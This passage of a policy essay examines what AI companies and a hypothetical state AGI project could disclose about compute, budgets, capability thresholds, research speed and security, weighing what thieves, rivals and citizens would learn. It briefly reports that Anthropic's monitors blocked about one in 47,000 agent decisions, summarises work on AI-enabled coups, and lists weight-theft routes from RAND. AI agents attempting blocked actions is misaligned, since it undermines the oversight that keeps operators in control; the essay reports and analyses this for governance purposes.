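
A government tester can avoid some of these difficulties. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and had averaged 22 steps. The institute described the exercise in general terms and acknowledged that the network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-guarded company's network. With only 10 attempts, the true success rate could also be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Still, readers learn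 what the test was, who ran it and how often the model succeeded, without being given a method of attack.

### Measuring research inside a company

In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish figures on its own operations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should know how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute.

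The most quoted figure is that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, designed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The percentage therefore depends on how the company divides work into tasks and how Claude rates its own role. Nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement, although the rise over six months is probably too large to be explained by definitions alone.

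Anthropic published other figures as percentages without totals, which hides scale by design. In a sample week in July, safety received about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and about 12 percent of the compute for research driven by AI. If Anthropic's research compute doubled and the safety share fell from 6 to 4 percent, safety work would get a third more compute, but the published share would make it look neglected. The agent figures are more informative. In August, Anthropic's monitors checked more than 1 billion agent decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. Those figures show that agents often try things they should not, without showing a thief how to get past the monitor.

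Outsiders have tried to estimate from such figures how much research has sped up. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, and concluded that researchers had become more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagreed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, examined a reported fourfold gain in productivity and guessed, with low confidence, that the true factor was about 1.55. Neither figure can be compared directly with Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration," a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress, because that pace rises by less than productivity does. The Redwood post estimates that a true fourfold gain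 in productivity would bring the pace close to a doubling.

METR went further, spending about 11 weeks from mid-August studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment's main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the speedup.

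Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that explaining the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Harold Urey similarly worried in 1945 that the Smyth Report would show rivals which approaches had worked and let them skip the rest. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

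METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and which findings depended on it. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than the classified declarations in Twitter's lawsuit because readers know roughly what is missing, though they still have to trust METR about what the missing material contains.

That trust matters because the public and private accounts differed. METR also read a confidential version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August, and judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had also seen confidential material when it reviewed the February edition, and it did not think that report adequately supported its conclusion that the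 risk was very low (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). In July Anthropic reported that Opus 5 did not cross its dramatic-acceleration threshold, but after the November assessment Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Research may have sped up in between, or Anthropic and Cotra may interpret the threshold differently.

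### The retreat from publishing compute

AI companies once published technical details that they now keep secret. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights, 175 billion, and the training compute, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, along with the hardware, the construction of the training data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told a reporter that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition.

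Most developers of closed models followed. Developers who release the weights have less reason to, since anyone who downloads a model can count its weights. Meta reported in 2024 that it used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Training data has become obscure too. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index of company openness, found Anthropic's documents unclear about the specific sources of Claude 4's training data.

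People estimated compute despite the secrecy, but the public debate lacked official figures. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leaked data put GPT-4's training at about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. It also reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than the model before it in pretraining, the first long stage of training on text. Commentators were then arguing over whether making models bigger had stopped working, and an official figure would have helped settle the question. It would also have revealed to rivals that OpenAI had found a way to build a better model with less pretraining compute.

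In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which is close to the information it had stopped publishing. The figures appear in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.99, or 37 percent. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, or 40 percent, and a recent model had about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at that point.

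Pachocki wants companies to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they can monitor AI behavior better. He acknowledges that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands but thinks shared safety measures are more important. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually treat such data as trade secrets. The damage is limited because OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, so a rival with a loss of 0.80 on different text cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind.

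Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, lists some of his comparisons. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks:

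| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable.

The table also shows how two results can together reveal something about technique. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points, so nearly all of the gain must have come after pretraining. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws the same conclusion about most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. In late 2024, rivals could have used this information to decide where to spend their money. By the end of 2026 it was no longer news, because the whole industry was using reinforcement learning.

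Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. Although this is only an upper limit, it helps outsiders correct estimates based on the size of the data centers, which could have been too high by a factor of ten or more. A less efficient rival can also learn from the figure that a better method exists.

### What the law makes public

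No law has forced companies to resume publishing training compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Before they release a new model above the compute threshold, they must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

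Developers report some other information only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and all developers above the threshold must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary, which will cover very few companies. If the summary lists one incident in a year when newspapers described one accident, readers could guess which company reported it.

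New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *AI #148*, by thezvi, describes it as the state's version of California's SB 53. The act follows SB 53 closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, which American companies have been reluctant to describe. Developers must also document training compute and test results, but they give these documents to the EU's AI Office only when it asks. They must notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission must publish a list of models it considers to pose systemic risk. For most models, being on that list would reveal only a minimum level of compute.

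Kaplan's disclosure shows a weakness in using compute to decide who must publish. California's SB 53 counts the compute used in later training as well as in pretraining. If his figure does too, most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below the state's threshold, and Anthropic's reports on them are largely voluntary. The same models would probably still be above the European threshold.

Some researchers would choose more deliberately which figures go to which audience. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics such as how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to equipment instead of staff. astrangeattractor's summary of the paper, which has the same title, notes that some of these metrics may be suitable to share only with governments or outside auditors. Anthropic has suggested that governments could require risk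 reports from every leading developer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic calls for more transparency as AI begins to build itself*.

### Whether an announcement helps rivals catch up

OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, is the best-known test of whether Smyth's "great disclosure" has a counterpart in AI.

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of its reasoning model 69 days later. It released the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, DeepSeek reported scores of 79.8 percent for R1 and 79.2 percent for o1.

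Along with the score, OpenAI had explained that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step, and that results improved with more of this training and more time to think. From this, rivals could tell which approach to fund. OpenAI did hide the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model anyway. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published a paper on the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1, and applied the method to mathematics. Its preview came so soon after o1's that it must have built on work already under way.

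DeepSeek may also have copied from the outputs of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of this. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in its base model's training data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but denied copying them on purpose. Such answers could have improved the base model, but they explain DeepSeek's success at reasoning less well, because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning. DeepSeek also trained a version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through trial and error without example solutions.

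Alibaba released a reasoning model in November 2024, Google released one in December, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, presented one on the same day as R1. They may all have been reacting to OpenAI or following the same published research. The dates are a poor basis for policy, since OpenAI's announcement probably made rivals more confident in work that several of them had already begun.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best models with downloadable weights were about a year behind the best closed models. In October 2025, it estimated that they were about three months behind on its capability index. These estimates measure how long rivals took to catch up, but they don't show how long rivals would have taken without an announcement. Finding that out would require cases where a company kept a new capability secret, and such cases seldom become public.

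Announcing a model that is already on sale probably reveals little, because competitors can buy access and test it themselves, as they could with o1 from the first day. An announcement about an unreleased model can reveal more. For most of August 2026, competitors could not test Astra, and the best evidence they had was OpenAI's statement that it might be at the Critical level.

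## What a state AGI project could publish

A state AGI project might never sell access to its models, in which case outsiders could not test them as they tested o1. The public would have to rely on official figures, leaks and photographs of buildings. No government seems to have announced such a project by December 2026, but the United States has already put some of the supporting arrangements in place, including part of the secrecy.

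### What exists in late 2026

The nearest American effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) gives its aim as "building the world's most powerful scientific platform." According to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*, the administration expanded it in July to more than 15 agencies, with $5 billion in federal money, and eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in tools and computing in October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. These projects apply AI to work such as fusion energy and chip design, and are not a government attempt to build AGI.

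Citizens can learn very little from the Genesis Mission's $2.4 billion topline. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* points out that the companies pledged credits and tools, not cash, and that the White House did not say how many years the pledges cover, how the agencies will share them or how their value was calculated.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and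 Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments, and none of them is a promise to tell the public anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They plan to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and hold the first oversight committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

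Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is a task force, not a laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) explains, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role. Its charter includes reviewing how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the force was telling companies to report incidents. Clayton's office already publishes the intelligence total and the surveillance statistics, so his staff know how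 to release figures about secret work.

The government is already keeping secret the AI model tests that Trump ordered in June. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met its August deadline for the testing framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies may give the government up to 30 days' access before a release, and that no rule requires anyone to publish the results or say who took part. The large companies have read the rules but most open-source developers have not, so a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants them published (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

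Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares the arrangement unfavorably with drug approval and car safety, where the tests are public. It also defends some of the secrecy, because early access lets the government see which offensive cyber abilities are coming. That is a reason to hide the test questions and some results, but not to hide who took part.

### What the proposals say about disclosure

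Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers in a secure facility. He writes at length about keeping model weights and research methods from China, but does not work out what the project would tell voters. For accountability, he relies mainly on constitutional checks and a normal chain of command. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The details of its recommendation concerned multi-year contracts and priority access to supplies, not publication.

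Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, comes closer. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that a few leaders could seize power if they alone controlled the strongest AI. They want projects to share information about their models' capabilities, the rules their models follow and the uses of their compute, and to give several independent parties access. They advise governments to avoid a single centralized project unless other risks require one, and to protect any such project against a coup. Another Forethought paper proposes an allied project modeled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States founded with other countries in 1964, and focuses on how the member governments would share control. Neither paper separates the figures that a classified project could publish from those that only cleared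 overseers should see.

The newer calls for public control are no more specific. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for the government to nationalize the AI companies. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* argues from the example of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that has produced electricity since the 1930s, but does not discuss what an AI equivalent would publish. The TVA's yearly filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission would be a good precedent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, observes that comparable transparency reports and outside audits depend on steps the proposal does not specify. For a state project, one such step would be to define each figure publicly before anyone has a reason to distort the definition.

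Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogy is a poor guide to disclosure. The wartime project could plan one large release of information for when it succeeded, because using the bomb would reveal its existence. An AGI project may have no such moment, since its models would improve gradually and officials could always say that the sensitive part was still ahead. It would therefore need a disclosure timetable that did not depend on success.

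### What a thief needs

RAND, the institute where Alchian identified the hydrogen bomb's ingredient, published the standard study of theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. Sella Nevo and his colleagues describe five kinds of attacker and a security level meant to stop each one:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
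| 2 | Skilled professional | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading cyber power | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by such a power | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing an employee, stealing passwords, exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model and tampering with hardware before delivery. It says a company probably could not reach level 5, its highest security level, soon or without help from national security agencies.

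They recommend keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and limiting how fast data can leave the building. Speed limits work because the files are large. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about four and a half hours to transfer over a connection carrying 1 billion bits a second, and about six months at 1 million bits a second.

A thief wants to know where copies of the model are stored, who can open them and which defenses are weak. Knowing the project's budget or yearly compute doesn't make the theft easier.

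### Thirteen facts

The table assumes that readers know everything already public and that the project has only a few large sites.

| Fact | What a thief learns | What a rival state learns | What a citizen learns | Safest useful form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and legal basis | Almost nothing | That the state is committed | Who is in charge and under what law | Exact, at once |
| Budget | Almost nothing | Scale, and roughly how much it is building | Whether the cost is worth it | Exact yearly total |
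| Staff | How many people might take a bribe | Little | Whether the project is growing | Band |
| Yearly compute | Nothing | How much it may have to match | Whether activity matches the budget | Wide band, a year late |
| Largest training run | Nothing | What a given ability costs | Whether the project broke a limit | Yes or no against a public limit |
| Sites | Where to break in | Where to aim sabotage | Local effects on power and water | Withheld, unless too large to hide |
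| Capability thresholds reached | Which model is worth stealing | That the ability is possible | Which dangers to prepare for | Yes or no, with a short delay |
| Test scores | Which model is best | How far behind it is | Little beyond the thresholds | Withheld, committed for later |
| Serious incidents | A method, if described | Some weaknesses | Whether officials control the system | Exact count, leaving out break-ins |
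| People with access to the weights | How many targets there are | Little | Whether access is spreading | Band |
| Government uses by type | Nothing | Which agencies rely on it | Whether officials use it on citizens | Full list for domestic uses |
| Security standard met | How big an operation it needs | The same | Whether the promised protection exists | Yes or no on a legal minimum, a year late |
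| Known theft attempts | Whether anyone noticed its own attempt | The same | How serious the threat is | Count, three years late |

Publishing an AGI project's exact budget is riskier than publishing the intelligence total, because the project might spend most of its money on one or two clusters of chips. A rise of $38 billion would suggest about another gigawatt of capacity, on Epoch's assumption about costs. Publishing the exact total is still reasonable, because commercial satellites would show a gigawatt site anyway and because the budget is the figure Congress has the clearest power to change. Publishing construction spending separately would give rivals a better estimate of capacity but give voters little more to debate.

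Domestic uses deserve more openness than anything else in the table except the project's existence. If officials use the project's models to pick people for tax audits or to search intercepted messages, disclosing this tells a foreign government very little of value, and the people affected may be unable to object without it. Military and foreign intelligence uses could go in a classified annex for Congress, though publicly acknowledging that they exist would reveal little.

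Publishing the last row could help a thief, because an intruder who has stolen the weights and reads "no known theft attempts" learns that the guards missed the theft. Even if the count is one, two intruders might learn that at least one of them went undetected. The risk may be lower after three years, since by then the thief may have moved on and the project may have replaced the stolen model.

### Newly reached capabilities

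Suppose the project's newest model can break into well-defended networks without human help, and no company has announced a model that can. If officials publish that the model has reached this threshold, every rival learns that such a model is possible. Smyth considered the equivalent fact about the atomic bomb the greatest disclosure of 1945. Thieves also learn that this year's weights are worth a large operation to steal. If officials say nothing, hospitals and power companies lose time to prepare, and citizens don't know that their government has a tool it could use against them.

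Supporters of publishing can argue that such abilities spread within months anyway, and that OpenAI publicly declared Astra's Critical rating. A state project that reported no thresholds would be less open than the companies it had taken over. But these arguments are weakest when the project is far ahead of everyone else, and getting far ahead is the main reason people give for building such a project.

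Under a workable rule, the project could notify the congressional intelligence committees within days and the public at the earliest of three dates: when any outside model reaches the same threshold, when the government first uses the ability inside the country, or after six months. The first date ends secrecy that no longer protects anything. The second partly addresses Forethought's worry about leaders with exclusive control. Six months is a guess that roughly matches the recent gap between leading models and their imitators, and Congress should shorten it if progress speeds up.

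The rule would fail if the threshold were classified, as the one under the June order is. Officials could also set a threshold so high that a dangerous model falls just short of it. Publicly defining several thresholds on one scale would make that harder. The project could keep the test questions and scores secret, because knowing that a model scored 61 instead of 58 would help a rival measure its progress but wouldn't help a hospital decide what to repair.

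### The speed of automated research

If the project's models do much of its research, the pace of that research may matter to the public more than any other figure, since it determines how long everyone else has to adapt. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was about twice the earlier pace. At that speed, a six-month delay in publishing hides a year of progress at the old rate, and at ten times the old pace it would hide five years. A delay that is acceptable for budget figures would therefore make this figure useless.

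Publishing that research is going twice as fast would not show a rival how to speed up its own, although it would suggest that paying for automation works. The bigger danger is that a government told of a tenfold speedup might decide it had only months to act and prefer sabotage to waiting. But a government told nothing might assume a tenfold speedup when the real one was twofold. Nobody has good evidence about which mistake is more likely.

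The project could report its speed in three wide bands: less than twice the 2024 pace, two to five times that pace, and more than five times. The auditor should estimate the speed every quarter, because officials may exaggerate it to win money or understate it to avoid a pause. Publishing the top band is hardest to justify because it would alarm a rival most. Officials could first warn the rival privately and explain what limits apply, but they should still publish it, because citizens would otherwise get no warning when they most need one.

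A project could also publish how it divides its compute, which is informative and safer than publishing the total because the shares don't reveal it. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) calls for companies to pledge at least 75 percent of their compute to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans, with outside evaluators checking. Townhall says that companies spend less than 40 percent of their compute on inference, meaning running finished models, and treats the rest as part of a race to self-improvement. But a model that writes code for its own successor is also doing inference. A state project could report 80 percent inference while using nearly all of it for automated research, so the published share should be defined by who receives the output.

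### Security weaknesses

An official who admits that the project is at RAND's security level 3 tells foreign intelligence services that about 100 people, a year and $10 million may be enough to steal the weights. If the project publishes its level only when the news is good, those services will be able to infer the same thing from its silence in other years.

Foreign intelligence services probably know a good deal about the defenses already, because they test them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin calls it "entirely possible" that China is stealing weights from American companies and so has more extensive access to their models than the US government does. He offers no evidence for this there, but if he is right, secrecy about weak security hides it from voters and smaller criminals while the most capable thief already knows about it. Hiding it from smaller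 criminals is still useful, because a gang that could never defeat level 4 might try if it learned that the project had stalled at level 2.

The law could require a particular level and oblige the project to stop training stronger models while it falls short. Officials would publish the requirement and, a year later, whether they had met it. Software researchers do something similar when they give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it in public. The congressional committees would hear of a failure immediately. A year would be too short to fix some flaws, such as a building with the wrong wiring. For these, the law could allow one extension, which the auditor would have to approve and the statement would have to mention.

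### Why anyone should believe the figures

An auditor with a security clearance can check records that the public can't see. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would be a natural choice, with technical help from an organization such as METR. The auditor should compare chip invoices, electricity meter readings and the logs of every job the chips ran. Because different people keep these records, a project that hid half its work would have to falsify all of them consistently.

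Each year the auditor would publish a short opinion saying which figures it had checked, what it could not check, and whether anyone had limited its work. METR obtained a similar right to report redactions at Anthropic. If the sentence "nobody limited our work" disappeared one year, readers would infer that someone had, just as they infer that a company has received a secret order when it drops its warrant canary. The accord's auditors would be a poor model because they report to a committee of the company's own board. A state project's auditor should serve a fixed term and answer to Congress, so that the project's managers can't replace it.

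Outsiders can make their own estimates as a second check, without anyone's permission. These estimates are too rough to confirm how much compute a particular model used. But if officials reported a budget of $5 billion while satellite images showed a new gigawatt site, something would be wrong, because such a site should cost several times as much.

Cryptographic commitments can help reveal whether officials have altered a record before releasing it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code (64 characters for SHA-256, a common one). Anyone with the file can compute the code, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to make a second file with the same code. The project could write its exact figures in a file, publish only the code now, and release the file in ten years. If anyone had changed a digit, the file would no longer produce the published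 code.

A short secret needs extra protection. If outsiders know that the staff numbers between 2,000 and 4,999, they can compute all 3,000 possible codes in less than a second and see which one fits. So officials first attach a long random number r to the figure x and publish

c = H(x, r),

where H is the hash function. With 256 random bits there are about 10^77 possible values of r, far too many to try. If each figure has its own random number and code, officials can open the staff figure after two years and the test scores after ten, without one revealing the other. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar scheme for countries that want to declare their warheads early and reveal the details in steps.

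A commitment proves that a record hasn't changed, but the record could have been false from the start, so the auditor should sign the file before anyone computes the code. Officials could also refuse to open the file or claim to have lost the random numbers. A standard method called secret sharing can prevent this by splitting the file into three parts, any two of which can rebuild it. If Congress, the courts and the National Archives each held one part, a president would need the help of two of them to suppress the record. Voters today would still learn nothing from a commitment. It would mostly influence officials, who would know while writing the record that someone will read it.

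### Objections

Critics may say that published figures would speed up a race. A rival that sees a budget double may double its own, though nobody could prove that publication was the cause. But without the figures, a rival government would plan from satellite images, spies and fear, and would probably still know more than voters do. The objection is strongest for thresholds and research speed, which satellites can't show, so the project should publish thresholds after a delay and research speed only as a rough band. A published figure could also calm a rival that had feared worse.

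The figures could also reassure people falsely. Seven incidents in a year may mean that the project is careful, or that its monitors miss most of what happens. The surveillance totals had this weakness when FBI analysts used filters that nobody counted. Clear definitions and an auditor's list of unchecked items would reduce the problem but not remove it. It would also help to publish each count with the amount of activity it covers, since seven incidents among a thousand agents is a very different record from seven among a million. A bad figure can be worse than none if readers trust it too much, so officials should drop any measure that the auditor can't support.

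A later government could stop publishing, as happened with the warhead count. Congress could copy the intelligence budget law, which does not let publication lapse without notice, and could also make part of the project's funding depend on the statement. Cryptographic commitments would make a gap easy to notice, because the public would have a code but no matching file. Congress could still repeal these requirements, but it would have to do so in public.

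### A model statement and an attempt to break it

Everything in this statement is invented. The project publishes it on 1 March 2030.

| Federal AGI Project | Fiscal 2028 | Fiscal 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AGI Project Act | Unchanged |
| Money spent | $24.9 billion | $31.4 billion |
| Staff, with contractors | 2,000–4,999 | 2,000–4,999 |
| Compute used | 1–3 × 10^28 FLOP | Due March 2031 |
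| Any training run above 10^28 FLOP | Yes | Due March 2031 |
| Cyberattack threshold | Not reached | Reached |
| Biological weapons threshold | Not reached | Not reached |
| Pace of research against 2024 | 2–5 times | 2–5 times |
| Serious incidents, leaving out break-ins | 4 | 7 |
| People with access to the weights | 100–499 | Fewer than 100 |
| Uses inside the country | Medical research, tax fraud | The same, and border control |
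| Legal security minimum | Met | Due March 2031 |
| Known theft attempts | Due March 2032 | Due March 2033 |

The auditor's opinion and a 64-character code appear below the table. The auditor reports no limits on its work, and the code commits the project to its exact figures.

A rival could learn a few things by dividing the published figures. The project spent between $6 million and $16 million per person in 2029, so most of the money went on equipment, as anyone would have guessed. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the year's spending could have added at most about 830 MW. The compute lines are more useful to a rival and reveal more than officials intended, although each would have passed a review on its own. One run in 2028 used more than 10^28 FLOP, and the whole year's work used at most 3 × 10^28. The largest run therefore used between 10^28 and 3 × 10^28 FLOP, which was at least a third of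 the year's compute.

Comparing the two years shows that spending rose by $6.5 billion, enough for about 170 MW of extra construction if all of it paid for buildings and chips. It also shows that a model crossed the cyberattack threshold within a known twelve-month period. The narrower access band shows that at least one person lost access to the weights. A thief might look for former insiders with a grievance, although the statement doesn't show whether there is one former insider or several hundred.

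An analyst could match the 170 MW to power company filings, but the list of candidates would be long because many customers ask for that much electricity and some of the money certainly went elsewhere. Matching would work better with the published compute band. If satellites showed a single 700 MW site with the newest chips, it could do at most about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, so the band would mean that the chips ran at roughly 19 to 56 percent of their top speed. If the result were near 90 percent instead, a rival would learn that the project had found a much better way to keep its chips busy.

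Widening the compute band to 10^28–10^29 FLOP fixes both problems. The largest run could then be anywhere in a tenfold range, and the chips could have run at anywhere from 19 to 100 percent of top speed. Citizens would learn less, because the project's compute could grow almost tenfold without leaving the band. They would probably still notice such growth in the budget, unless most of it came from cheaper or better chips.
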